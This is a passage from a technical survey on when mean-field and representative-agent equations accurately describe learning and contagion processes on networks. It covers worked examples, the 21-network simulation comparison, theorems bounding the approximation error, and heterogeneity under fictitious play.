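The variance of the population share is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of agents, divided by N². Only Nd of the N² pairs are neighbours, so even if each had the largest possible covariance, 1/4, they would add only d/(4N) to the variance, which vanishes in a large population of fixed degree. The share can therefore be predictable even when neighbours are strongly correlated, as long as distant agents are nearly independent, but the mean-field equation requires near-independence between neighbours because they are the ones who interact.

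The contact model on a ring shows the difference exactly. Each agent starts with A with probability 1/2, independently of the others. An agent who plays B adopts A at rate 1/2 for each neighbour who plays A, and agents who play A never switch back. All agents have the same starting probability and the same degree, so replacing them with one representative introduces no error. The mean-field equation for the share x of agents who play A is dx/dt = x(1 − x), with solution x = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

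For the exact answer, consider an agent who starts with B. It switches when A arrives from the left or from the right. The nearest A on one side is a random number of steps away, and the total waiting time over those steps turns out to be exponential with rate 1/4. The probability that A has arrived from neither side is exp(−t/4) squared, so the exact share playing A is

1 − ½ exp(−t/2).

At t = 2 this is 0.816, whereas the mean-field equation gives 0.881. With a million agents, the standard deviation of the share is at most 0.0022, so almost every run comes out close to 0.816. Runs can therefore agree closely with each other even when the equation is inaccurate.

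The same calculation works on a large random regular graph, where each of an agent's neighbours leads to a separate branch. For d greater than 2, the share still playing B is

½ [(1 + exp((d − 2)t/d))/2]^(−d/(d − 2)).

| Degree | Exact share of A at t = 2 | Mean-field share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.816 | 0.881 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.877 | 0.881 | 0.004 |

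At the higher degrees, doubling the degree d roughly halves the gap. A larger population at the same degree would not reduce it, and Keliger and Ráth prove that in general the average error doesn't vanish on graphs of fixed degree.

The population share can also be unpredictable. Keliger and Ráth give the example of a star on which the centre influences everyone else but nobody influences the centre. If the others start with B and the centre starts with A in half the runs, then at t = 1 the share of A is about 63% in those runs and zero in the rest. The share varies this much because the centre is the only source of influence for all the other agents. For networks with equal influence in both directions, Keliger and Ráth show that the share is predictable for every process of this kind if and only if a rumour from a random agent cannot reach a fixed proportion of a growing population in a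 fixed time.

Correlation between neighbours does no harm to the equation if the learning rule is linear. Suppose that each agent simply copies a random neighbour once per unit of time on average, whatever the payoffs. This is the voter model, and the probability that i plays A changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = (1/d) Σⱼ pⱼ − pᵢ.

The equation contains no joint probabilities, so it needs no closure approximation. On a ring with independent fifty-fifty starting states, the covariance between neighbours reaches 0.12 by t = 1, but the equation remains exact.

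### What slower learning removes

An agent can also average over time instead of over neighbours. *Learning to play public good games* (Bladon and Galla, 2011) works out how this affects the correlations. Its players choose whether to contribute to a common pot, share in it without contributing, or abstain for a small fixed payoff. Each player keeps a score for every action and chooses by the softmax rule, but updates the scores only after a batch of Ω rounds, using the average payoff each action would have earned.

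Strategies stay fixed within a batch, so its Ω rounds are independent repetitions. The covariance between two players' average payoffs, including any that comes from sharing an opponent, is therefore 1/Ω times its value for a single round. The resulting fluctuations in strategies are of order 1/√Ω. As Ω goes to infinity, the noise disappears and each player responds to the expected payoff against the product of the opponents' strategies. This individual-level mean field becomes exact even in a group of three, where no player has many neighbours.

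The deterministic limit can be inaccurate for players who update after only a few rounds. In Bladon and Galla's simulations, players who updated after every round kept cycling in settings where the deterministic equations settle down. An expansion around the deterministic limit described these cycles only roughly at a batch size of Ω = 1, and better at 10 and 100. The expansion needs larger batches to be accurate near the point where the deterministic equations themselves start to cycle.

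In Q-learning, a small learning rate α has much the same effect as a large batch. By the variance formula in the previous section, the rate of 0.4 that Wang and colleagues use smooths an action's payoff about as well as averaging over four plays of that action, and a rate of 0.02 does so about as well as averaging over 99 plays.

Slow learning doesn't remove lasting differences between neighbourhoods. Suppose cooperation probabilities average 1/2 and vary across agents with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each agent has four neighbours. The share of cooperators among an agent's neighbours fluctuates from round to round with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging over 100 rounds cuts this to 0.025. But the expected share also varies between neighbourhoods, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averaging over more rounds doesn't reduce that. The individual-level equations include these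 differences, which the representative-agent equation leaves out. Bladon and Galla found such differences on a network with one central player. As they gave this player more neighbours, it contributed less and defected more, even in the noiseless limit, while the outer players mostly abstained more often.

Noise from small batches can also change which equilibrium the population reaches. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, simulated 10,000 agents on a random regular graph of degree 4, fewer than 1% of whom initially played the action that is best for everyone if all adopt it. At β = 1, agents who averaged over few rounds reached the efficient outcome across a much wider range of payoffs than slower learners, who averaged over many. The slower learners stayed in the inefficient equilibrium because their fluctuations were too weak to move them out of it. At β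 = 10, the number of rounds made little difference. A deterministic equation that is accurate for slow learners may therefore be wrong for fast ones playing the same game on the same graph.

### The comparison on 21 real networks

Before these bounds existed, researchers had to judge accuracy mostly by simulation. Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, ran the broadest early comparison, on 21 networks that included social networks, the internet and a power grid. They separated three assumptions. The first is that an agent's neighbours are independent of each other, which fails if they are linked to each other. The second is that agents of equal degree behave alike, which fails if the network has distinct communities. The third is that an agent is independent of its own neighbours.

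They tested the contact model in which agents also drop A, the voter model, and a model of oscillators that synchronise. None of these is a learning rule with payoffs. For the contact model they used one equation per degree, which is more detailed than a representative agent but less so than the individual-level mean field. They set the rate of spread so that the theory predicted a long-run share of 50%, and measured how far the simulated share, averaged over several hundred runs, fell below 50%.

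| Network | Mean degree | Mean degree of neighbours | Relative error, contact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Oklahoma | 102 | 186 | 0.01 |
| Internet (autonomous systems) | 4.0 | 474 | 0.03 |
| Scientific co-authorship | 8.9 | 20 | 0.08 |
| PGP encryption users | 4.6 | 13 | 0.16 |
| Electronic circuit | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| US power grid | 2.7 | 4.0 | 0.29 |

Surprisingly, the theory was nearly as accurate on the internet network as on a Facebook network with a mean degree of 102, even though the internet network has a mean degree of 4 and 96% of its nodes have ten links or fewer. In both networks, the neighbours of a typical node have many links. Gleeson and colleagues explain that a single link has little effect on a neighbour with hundreds of others, so treating that neighbour's state as independent introduces little error. They proposed the mean degree of neighbours as a simple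 predictor of accuracy.

To find out which assumption caused the error, they built random networks of 10,000 nodes, each with 3 or 12 links, and almost no triangles or communities. They kept the mean degree at 4.8 and varied how often nodes of the same degree were linked to each other. The error was largest when nodes of degree 3 were linked only to each other. They also measured the correlation directly, by comparing the number of links between an A and a B with the number that independent neighbours would produce. The discrepancy grew as the mean degree of neighbours fell. In a second set of networks with a mean degree of 5, lowering the mean degree of neighbours from 11 to 5 raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16.

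Their explanation covers only the influence of a small node on a hub. The hub's influence on the small node is strong and also creates covariance. In the contact model, this covariance is small because a hub's state is close to certain. If each link transmits A as fast as agents drop it, a hub with 474 neighbours, half of them playing A, plays A 99.6% of the time. Its covariance with any neighbour then can't exceed 0.005. A hub in a game with averaged payoffs need not be so predictable. If it plays A half the time and its small neighbours follow it, the covariance can be large. The rule therefore calls for caution when applied to learning in games.

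Even within the study, the rule depended on what was measured. For the voter model, Gleeson and colleagues measured how long a population took to agree. On the internet network, about 8% of simulation runs were still undecided at the time when the theory predicted 1%. The theory correctly predicted the average share playing each action, as it must for a linear rule, but the time to agreement depends on fluctuations within a single run. A pair approximation reduced their error measure on this network from 0.44 to 0.08.

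### Later work on clustering and accuracy

Clustering mattered less to the accuracy of mean-field theory than expected from the list of assumptions. In the 2011 data, a network of characters in Marvel comics had the highest clustering coefficient, 0.78, and an error of only 0.02, while the power grid had a coefficient of 0.08 and the largest error. Clustering can matter more for a pair approximation on a sparse graph. Gleeson and colleagues took a network of degree 3 in which every node belonged to a triangle and rewired it at random to remove the triangles. The mean-field theory for the voter model was still inaccurate, but the pair approximation, which had failed on the original network, now worked well.

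Proofs have since confirmed that having many neighbours matters. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* proves this for the individual-level mean field, including cases where agents interact in groups. Keliger and Ráth show that the dependence between two agents at any fixed time is at most of order 1/d, however clustered the graph, provided that no agent receives far more influence than the average.

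When links differ in strength, their weights matter as well as the number of neighbours. Qu and Wang (2016) studied this case by simulation in *The Accuracy of Mean-Field Approximation for Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Spreading*. Suppose an agent has 100 neighbours, one with half the total weight and the others sharing the rest equally. If the neighbours act independently, their weighted average varies as much as the average of about four equally weighted neighbours.

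Correlations are hardest to neglect when a process is close to the point where an action only just survives. Gleeson and colleagues avoided such points. *Cluster approximations for probabilistic systems* gives an example on networks of degree 4. In the mean-field equation, A persists once its rate of spread per link exceeds 1/4 of the rate at which agents drop it. The pair approximation puts the threshold at 1/3. Between these values, A survives in the mean-field equation but dies out in the pair approximation, so even a moderate correlation changes the outcome.

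*Estimating the covariance structure of heterogeneous SIS epidemics on networks* (2016) estimates the covariance between any two agents in the contact model, which the mean-field approximation neglects. *Spectral properties and the accuracy of mean-field approaches for epidemics* (2019) looks for signs of correlation in the network's principal eigenvector, which weights each node by its own connections and those of its neighbours. Its criterion depends on whether this weight is spread across the network or concentrated on a few nodes. In the same paper, adding pair correlations to the individual-level equations improved accuracy overall. This pair theory did better with links between nodes of unlike degree if the network had very large hubs, and with links between nodes of similar degree if large hubs were rarer.

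## Error bounds for the path of the population

Errors in the rate of change accumulate over time, so the error in the population share can be large even when the covariance between neighbours is small. Several theorems directly bound the difference between the share of agents who play an action and the share that the mean-field equation predicts, over a fixed period from 0 to T.

### A well-mixed population

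Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic approximation of stochastic evolution in games*, proved the bound on which later work builds. In their model, chance picks one agent at a time to reconsider its action, and in a population of N this happens N times per unit of time. The probability of each change depends only on the current shares of the actions. The resulting rates of change must be Lipschitz, which means that for some constant L, a change of z in the shares alters the rates by at most Lz. With m actions, the probability that the shares stray more than ε from the mean-field path before time T is then at most

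2m exp(−cNε²),

where c depends on T and on the learning rule, but not on N or ε.

With two actions, the proof is short enough to sketch. Let X̄(t) be the actual share of agents who play A, and let x(t) solve the mean-field equation dx/dt = φ(x) from the same starting point. Then

X̄(t) − x(t) = ∫₀ᵗ [φ(X̄(s)) − φ(x(s))] ds + M(t).

M(t) is the accumulated noise, the sum of the differences between each revision's actual and expected effects on the share. One revision moves the share by at most 1/N, and there are about NT revisions by time T. The differences partly cancel, so M reaches only about √(T/N). M is a martingale, a process whose expected change is always zero, and standard martingale inequalities show that large values are exponentially unlikely. In Sridhar and Kar's version, M exceeds ε before time T with probability at most 2m exp(−Nε²/(2eᵀ)). For two actions, T = 1 and ε = 0.05,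 this bound is 4% with 10,000 agents and 0.04% with 20,000.

The integral accounts for the effect of existing errors on the rate of change. An error of size e changes the rate by at most Le, so errors can grow no faster than exp(Lt). Grönwall's inequality therefore limits the final error to exp(LT) times the largest value of M. All the bounds below contain a similar exponential factor.

### When every neighbourhood resembles the population

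Sridhar and Kar extend the theorem to networks using a matrix W, whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of agent j in agent i's view of the population. The weights in each row add up to 1. With averaged payoffs, wᵢⱼ is 1/dᵢ if agents i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Agent i responds to the weighted share Yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼXⱼ.

The first measure of the network, λ(W), measures how far neighbourhoods can differ from the whole population. If agents hold numbers that add up to zero, and each agent's number is then replaced with the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, λ is the largest possible ratio of the new root mean square to the old one. If every agent observes the whole population, all the averages are zero and so is λ. On a graph where every agent has d neighbours, λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix in absolute value, divided by d.

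The numbers that matter here are Xᵢ − X̄, which add up to zero. Averaging them over neighbours gives Yᵢ − X̄, so

(1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − X̄)² ≤ λ² X̄(1 − X̄) ≤ λ²/4.

A typical neighbourhood share is therefore within λ/2 of the population share, and the rate of change is within Lλ/2 of its mean-field value. The rest of the proof is the same as for a well-mixed population. If all agents follow the same rule and revise equally often, the error of the representative-agent equation is at most of order

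λ(W) + 1/√N,

multiplied by a factor exponential in T.

The inequality holds for every arrangement of actions on the network, so the proof needs no assumption about correlation. Neighbours' actions may be correlated, but if λ is small, no arrangement can make many neighbourhoods very different from the population.

Few sparse networks meet this condition, but nearly complete ones do. If each of 1,000 agents is linked to all but nine of the others, λ is at most about 0.1, whichever links are missing. If the agents instead form two groups of 500, with everyone linked inside each group and only a handful of links between the groups, λ is close to 1, even though each agent has about 499 neighbours. When one group plays A and the other plays B, no agent's neighbourhood resembles the population.

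### When each agent averages over many neighbours

The individual-level equations already include the graph, so they need a weaker condition. Sridhar and Kar's second measure is

θ(W) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²].

With averaged payoffs, θ is the square root of the average of 1/dᵢ. It is small if nearly all agents have many neighbours, no matter how those neighbours are arranged. In the two-group example, θ is about 0.045. For symmetric weights, Sridhar and Kar show that θ² is at most λ² + 1/N, so in a large population a small λ implies a small θ.

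They prove that the individual-level equations approximate the population share with an error at most of order θ(W) + 1/√N, again multiplied by a factor exponential in T. Agents may follow different rules and revise at different rates, but no agent can have too much influence. The total weight Σᵢ wᵢⱼ that other agents give to agent j enters the exponent, and the bound is useful in large populations only if the largest such total grows more slowly than log N. This condition excludes networks with very large hubs, including the Barabási–Albert graphs on which Wang and colleagues tested their equation.

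The proof is harder than the previous one because an agent's state is always 0 or 1, so only averages over many agents can come close to a probability such as 0.4. The error in the population average depends on the errors in neighbourhood averages, which depend on the errors in other weighted averages. Sridhar and Kar construct a family of weighted averages that includes all those arising in this way, and apply Grönwall's inequality to the largest error in the family.

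*Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* uses a simpler argument that also applies to individual agents. Here is the argument for the coordination game with logit choice on a graph where every agent has d neighbours.

1. Give each agent an imaginary twin with the same starting action, the same revision times and the same random draws. The agent responds to the actual share Yᵢ, and the twin to the mean-field value yᵢ.
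2. Since yᵢ is a fixed function of time, the twins do not affect each other. If they start independently, they stay independent, and each plays A with exactly the probability in the individual-level equations.
3. Let D(t) be the largest probability, over all agents, that an agent and its twin play different actions. Yᵢ can differ from yᵢ because some neighbours differ from their twins, which adds at most D on average. It can also differ because the share among d independent twins fluctuates by up to 1/(2√d).
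4. When an agent and its twin revise, their probabilities of choosing A differ by at most L|Yᵢ − yᵢ|. If they differed before the revision, they also have a new chance to agree. Hence

dD/dt ≤ L [D + 1/(2√d)] − D.

At any fixed time, D is therefore at most of order 1/√d. In this game L is 3β/4. If the response to payoffs is weak enough that β is below 4/3, L is less than 1, and revisions remove differences faster than they create them. The exponential factor then disappears, and D never exceeds L/(2(1 − L)√d), which is 1.5/√d for β = 1. At β = 10, L is 7.5 and the bound grows very quickly with time.

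### From 1/√d to 1/d

The twin argument counts every fluctuation in a neighbourhood as an error. But fluctuations above and below the mean partly cancel when we only want the probability that an agent plays A. For rules in which neighbours act on an agent one at a time, such as imitation or the contact model, Keliger and Ráth improve the bound from order 1/√d to order 1/d. If others influence each agent at a total rate of at most δ, and no single agent contributes more than r to that rate, then the individual-level equations give every agent's probability to within

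2t exp(2δt) r.

If every agent has d neighbours and on average looks at one of them per unit of time, then δ is 1 and r is 1/d. The agents' starting states must be independent, as they are in any fixed starting configuration, and only one agent may change state at a time.

The proof traces influence backwards in time, as in the bound on covariance, but does so twice using the same random events. The first version follows the actual process. In the second, each influence comes from a new, independent copy of the neighbour, even if that neighbour has already appeared. The copies form a tree with no repeated agents, and the individual-level equations give the exact probability of the state at its root. The two versions agree unless the same agent appears twice, for example because i influenced j and j then influenced i. The probability of a repeat is of order 1/d.

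In general, the error bound cannot be of better order than 1/d. In the contact model where nobody gives up A and each person starts with A with probability 1/2, Keliger and Ráth's theorems put the average error at t = 1 between 0.008/d and 14.8/d. On a large random regular graph, the exact formula from the previous section gives about 0.06/d. Since the lower bound does not depend on the population's size, a larger population does not remove the error at a fixed degree.

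A bound on the average error over all agents, rather than on the worst agent's error, can also cover some networks with hubs. In one example, a type of random graph, the largest degree grows much faster than the average degree d, but the average error is still of order 1/d. Influence adds up over links here, unlike in models with averaged payoffs, so an agent with more links changes faster.

These results bound the error in probabilities. To bound the error in the share observed in a single run, we must add its random fluctuation, which is of order 1/√N under the same conditions. With 10,000 agents and a degree of 100, both terms are of order 0.01.

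### The cost of averaging over a random network

Researchers often know how many links groups have with each other but not who is linked to whom. Dionigi and Keliger (2025), in *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations*, calculate the error that results from this missing information. In their model, the population has a few large groups, and the probability that two agents are linked depends only on their groups. One equation per group and action replaces the individual-level equations. With a single group, this is the representative-agent equation. Each neighbour influences an agent separately, these influences add up, and the average degree d must grow at least as fast as some power of N.

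Dionigi and Keliger divide the error in a group's share into three parts: the random fluctuation of the actual share around its mean, of order 1/√N; the error of the individual-level equations, of order 1/d; and the error from replacing the actual links with their expected number. The third part depends on how the population starts. In the worst case it is of order 1/√d and dominates the total. If the starting probabilities within each group are nearly equal, meaning that their mean squared difference from the group average is at most of order 1/d, the third part falls to order 1/d and the total error is of order max(1/d, 1/√N).

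The worst case can occur in an artificial process where an agent in state a moves to b when it meets an agent in state c, and nothing else happens. Every random graph contains some set of agents with noticeably more links among themselves than expected. If each member of this set starts in a or c with equal probability, and everyone else starts in b, where they have no effect, all the changes happen inside the set, and faster than an equation based on the average density of links predicts. The relative excess of links and the resulting error are both of order 1/√d.

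Dionigi and Keliger argue that someone with only local information could not construct such a start, because it requires detailed knowledge of the whole graph. For example, if agents initially adopt A with a probability proportional to their degree, the start still counts as homogeneous, because degrees in these graphs vary by only about 1/√d relative to their mean. The condition applies to the probabilities of the initial actions, not to the actions themselves. It holds if everyone tosses a fair coin, since all the probabilities are 1/2, but fails if a researcher fixes half the population on A and half on B, since the probabilities are then 1 and 0.

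Even a perfectly homogeneous start leaves an error of order 1/d, which need not come from correlations. In another of their examples, each agent switches once from a to b, at a rate equal to its degree divided by d. Given the graph, the agents switch independently, but the share still in a at t = 1 is about e⁻¹(1 + 1/(2d)), while the averaged equation gives e⁻¹. The two differ because an agent's probability of still being in a is a convex function of its degree, so the average probability is higher than the probability at the average degree. At d = 16 the difference is about 0.01. It would vanish if influences were averaged over neighbours instead of added, since every agent would then switch at the same rate.

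### What the rates mean in numbers

On a random regular graph of degree d, θ is 1/√d, and λ is close to 2√(d − 1)/d when N is large. For comparison, the last column of the table shows an actual error, the gap between the exact and mean-field shares at t = 2 in the contact model from the previous section.

| Degree d | θ | λ | 1/d | Actual gap, contact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
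| 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

The θ, λ and 1/d columns give the rate at which each bound shrinks as the degree grows, but each bound also has a multiplier that depends on the learning rule and the length of time. In the contact example, Keliger and Ráth's upper bound at t = 2 is 218/d, while the actual gap is roughly 0.1/d. The gap does fall about as fast as 1/d, but the bound is some two thousand times too large and exceeds 1 for any degree below 218.

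For a sharper learning rule the multiplier can be much larger. In the coordination game with β = 10, the argument with λ limits the error at T = 1 to about 380λ, even in an infinite population. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 on a random regular graph would then require nearly six billion neighbours per agent. The equation may be accurate with fewer, because the proof assumes that every error pushes in the same direction and that the learning rule always responds as steeply as it does near its threshold. The theorems are most useful for choosing between approximations and for predicting how accuracy will change with the network, while simulation is a better guide to the size of the error.

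### A coordination game on a ring

Sridhar and Kar tested the two approximations on the coordination game from the first section, in which A is the better choice only when more than two thirds of an agent's neighbours play it. They placed 1,000 agents on a ring and linked each to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. They set β to 10 and had 80% of the agents start with A.

If each agent on this network is linked to a fraction γ of the population, θ is 1/√(γN), which vanishes as N grows, while λ approaches sin(πγ)/(πγ) rather than zero. With 100 neighbours, θ is 0.10 and λ is 0.98; with 500, θ is 0.04 and λ is 0.64. The theorems therefore support the individual-level equations in a large population, but not the representative-agent equation.

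In the clustered start, the 200 agents who played B were next to each other on the ring. With both 100 and 500 neighbours, the individual-level equations followed the simulated share closely. The representative-agent equation failed badly, predicting that the share of A would rise steadily towards a limit. In the random start, each agent began with A with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The representative-agent equation was accurate with 200, 500 and 800 neighbours.

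The first section gave the gap between the two approximations for logit choice. For a general rule, suppose that an agent who plays B switches to A at rate f(y) when a share y of its neighbours play A, and that an agent who plays A switches to B at rate g(y). The individual-level equations are

dpᵢ/dt = (1 − pᵢ) f(yᵢ) − pᵢ g(yᵢ).

Average them over all agents, then add and subtract the same rates evaluated at the population average p̄. The result is

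dp̄/dt = (1 − p̄) f(p̄) − p̄ g(p̄) + err,

err = (1/N) Σᵢ {(1 − pᵢ)[f(yᵢ) − f(p̄)] − pᵢ[g(yᵢ) − g(p̄)]}.

Without err, this is the representative-agent equation. Logit choice is the case f(y) = σ(β(3y − 2)) and g = 1 − f. In the contact model on a regular graph, f is proportional to y and g is constant, so err is proportional to minus the covariance between pᵢ and yᵢ across agents. Err is therefore negative when agents likely to play A are next to each other.

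The term can be evaluated at the start of Sridhar and Kar's simulations. The table shows how fast the share of A initially changes in each equation, starting from the agents' actual actions.

| Neighbours | Representative-agent equation | Individual-level, clustered start | Individual-level, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| 500 | +0.18 | −0.13 | +0.18 |

With the clustered start, A initially loses ground although 80% of the population plays it. An A player right next to the block of B players sees about half its 100 neighbours playing B, well over the third that makes B the better choice, and tends to switch. Agents further away see only A and have no reason to change, so nothing offsets the losses at the edges. With 500 neighbours, the block influences agents over a greater distance and A falls faster. The representative agent, however, always sees 80% of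 its neighbours playing A.

With the random start, the law of large numbers makes most neighbourhoods resemble the population at first. Sridhar and Kar found it somewhat surprising that the representative-agent equation also stayed accurate later, and suggested that its path might be stable under the individual-level equations. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* explains this more simply. With averaged payoffs, agents who start with the same probability stay identical under the individual-level equations, so the two approximations coincide (see the first section). The error is then at most of order 1/√d + 1/√N at any fixed time, whatever the value of λ.

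### Sharp choices and whole neighbourhoods

All these theorems require a Lipschitz learning rule. Exact best response is not Lipschitz, because an agent's choice jumps when the share of A crosses two thirds. Softmax choice is Lipschitz for any finite β, but L grows in proportion to β and appears in the exponent, so the bounds quickly become useless as β increases. They also become useless over long periods, unless the response is weak enough for errors to die out. In separate results, Benaïm and Weibull study how long a well-mixed population stays near a stable state.

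The 1/√d bounds apply to softmax choice over a whole neighbourhood. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* allows any locally Lipschitz dependence on the neighbourhood average, and its examples include Glauber dynamics, the version of logit choice used in physics. Keliger and Ráth's error bound, which improves the rate to 1/d, is not useful for softmax choice. Like their bound on covariance, it grows exponentially with M, the largest number of agents who can act together on another. It contains the factor M exp(2Mδt), and under softmax choice M in general equals the degree. A single neighbour then takes part in every revision, and its influence in their sense is no longer of order 1/d.

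The bound does apply if agents sample their neighbours. If an agent who revises applies the softmax rule to a random sample of five neighbours, M is 5 at any degree, and the error is of order 1/d, though with a very large multiplier. This is a different learning rule with a different mean-field equation, because a sample of five is noisy even if the degree is in the thousands.

For the full neighbourhood, a rough calculation still suggests an error of order 1/d. If an agent's neighbours are nearly independent, the share Yᵢ has variance yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/d, and the mean-field formula for the choice probability is wrong by about half this variance times the second derivative of the softmax function. In the coordination game, this error is at most about 0.1β²/d. With β = 10 and 100 neighbours, it can reach about 0.1 for an agent near the threshold. With β = 100, such an agent would need far more than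 a thousand neighbours for the error to be small. This expansion is not a proof, but it shows that the degree needed for accuracy depends strongly on β.

### Learners who move together and remember

The theorems also assume that agents revise one at a time or at independent random moments. The textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* gives a similar condition for models with discrete rounds, where the differential equation is a good approximation only if the probability of revising in any one round is low. When everyone revises in every round, the large-population limit is a difference equation, and it can behave quite differently. Take a well-mixed population in which each action pays the share of agents who play the other one. The differential equation for logit choice always settles at one half. If all agents revise together, the share follows

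xₜ₊₁ = σ(β(1 − 2xₜ)),

and for β above 2 it ends up alternating between a high and a low value, unless it starts at exactly one half.

Q-learners usually update at the same time, and their Q-values are continuous, whereas the theorems allow only a finite number of states per agent. In Benaïm and Weibull's model, one revision moves the population by 1/N, so the noise disappears as N grows. But in Q-learning, the learning rate α sets the size of an agent's steps, however many agents there are. A larger population makes the average more predictable, but an individual's path becomes smooth only if α also goes to zero.

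No published theorem appears to bound the error for softmax Q-learners with fixed neighbours. The papers on Q-learning discussed earlier derive their equations and check them by simulation. The twin argument suggests what a bound could look like, however. Let each twin draw its own actions and keep its own Q-values, but receive the expected payoff against its neighbours' twins in place of the actual payoff. Let Dₜ be the largest expected difference, over all agents, between an agent's Q-values and its twin's after t rounds. A difference in Q-values makes different actions more likely, different actions lead to different payoffs, and the actions of d independent neighbours add a fluctuation of order 1/√d. With bounded payoffs and independent initial Q-values, this gives

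Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + αK) Dₜ + αK′/√d,

where K depends on β and the payoffs, and K′ on the payoffs. After a fixed number of rounds, the difference is at most of order 1/√d, with a multiplier that grows like exp(αKt). On a graph where all agents start with the same distribution of Q-values, the twins remain statistically identical and one of them can represent the whole population.

This representative still chooses its actions at random and learns in discrete rounds, so it is closer to the models of Hu and colleagues than to the equation of Wang and colleagues, who also average over the agent's own choices. The error from averaging over those choices doesn't shrink as the degree grows, so even a proved bound of this kind would not cover it.

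## When many different agents can be replaced by one

The bounds based on λ(W) justify using a single representative agent only where nearly every neighbourhood resembles the whole population. On other networks, we need to know how large the error can be when agents differ. To isolate this error, suppose the population is infinite and agents act independently, so neighbours are uncorrelated. Agents may still differ in their number of neighbours, starting beliefs and surroundings. If their choice rule is nonlinear, applying it to the average agent does not give the average choice.

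### Half the curvature times the variance

Let z be an agent's estimate of how much more A pays than B. Under the softmax rule, the agent plays A with probability f(z) = σ(βz). Across the population, z has mean z̄ and variance V. A Taylor expansion around the mean gives

f(z) = f(z̄) + f′(z̄)(z − z̄) + ½ f″(z̄)(z − z̄)² + …

When we average over agents, the term with f′ disappears because the deviations from the mean cancel. What remains is

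average of f(z) ≈ f(z̄) + ½ f″(z̄) V.

The representative-agent model keeps only the term f(z̄). For the softmax rule, f″ is β² f(1 − f)(1 − 2f), which is positive when f is below one half and negative when above. Moderate differences between agents therefore move the average choice towards one half.

The table shows the probability of A for different gaps between the estimates of two equally common types, with β = 2 and an average estimate of −1.

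| Estimates of the two types | True average | Single representative | With the curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.158 | 0.119 | 0.159 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.259 | 0.119 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 and −2.5 | 0.369 | 0.119 | 0.479 |

In the last row, one type plays A 73% of the time and the other almost never does, while the representative agent plays it 12% of the time. The correction works well when β times the standard deviation of z is about 1, but overshoots badly when that product is 3.

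The previous section applied the same expansion to random fluctuations within one agent's neighbourhood. The variance of those fluctuations shrinks as the degree grows, but the variance between agents need not.

Differences between agents can also make a population easier to describe. Suppose that agents always choose a best response, but each has a different threshold for the share of neighbours who must play A before it prefers A, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 1/2 and 5/6. As the share playing A rises through this range, agents switch a few at a time, whereas a representative agent with the average threshold of 2/3 switches all at once. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) uses this smoothing to prove that the best responses of a continuous range of types can satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which those of a single type violate.

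### How learning can remove differences

The curvature term matters less if agents become more alike as they learn. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this happens in population network games under smooth fictitious play. In a population network game, each vertex of the graph is an infinite population, and each edge is a two-player game between random members of the two populations it connects. Under smooth fictitious play, an agent estimates how often a neighbouring population plays each action and uses softmax to choose its own action based on that estimate.

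Let μ(t) be an agent's belief about the probability of some action, and x̄(t) the average probability with which the neighbouring population actually plays it. Each agent observes x̄ and updates its belief by

(w + t + 1) μ(t + 1) = (w + t) μ(t) + x̄(t),

where w is the weight of the initial belief, measured in rounds of observation. Two agents with different beliefs about the same population add the same observation. After t rounds, the gap between them is therefore w/(w + t) of what it was at the start, whatever the game.

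To follow the whole population, Hu, Soh and Piliouras treat its beliefs as a moving cloud of points, as in the transport equation for Q-values. With p(μ, t) as the density of the cloud, the continuity equation for two actions is

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂μ [p (x̄ − μ)/(w + t + 1)].

Multiplying by μ or μ² and integrating gives equations for the mean belief μ̄ and the variance V:

dμ̄/dt = (x̄ − μ̄)/(w + t + 1)

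dV/dt = −2V/(w + t + 1).

The variance equation has the solution V(t) = [(w + 1)/(w + t + 1)]² V(0). If w is 10, about 27% of the variance remains after 10 rounds and 1% after 100.

These equations follow exactly from the continuity equation. The approximation is in x̄, the average choice of a population, which depends on the full distribution of its members' beliefs. The moment closure keeps only the mean and variance of that distribution. It replaces x̄ with the softmax choice at the mean belief, plus half the softmax's curvature there times the variance.

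*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result for smooth regret matching, in which each agent applies the softmax rule to its regrets. An agent's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the agent's actual strategy, averaged over past rounds. In the paper's continuous-time equation, the variance of regrets falls as 1/t².

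Hu, Hu and colleagues' derivation gives every agent in a population the same new regret in each round. Strictly, these regrets differ, because each agent compares an action's payoff with that of its own strategy. This does not affect softmax choices, because an agent subtracts the same amount from the payoff of every action, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Hu, Hu and colleagues claim the result for any smooth choice rule, but this argument does not cover rules that depend on the level of regret.

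### Where the learning ends up

As the variance goes to zero, so does the curvature term, and the mean equation approaches the equation for a population of identical agents. If we measure time by τ = ln[(w + t + 1)/(w + 1)], that equation for fictitious play is

dμ̄/dτ = f(μ̄) − μ̄,

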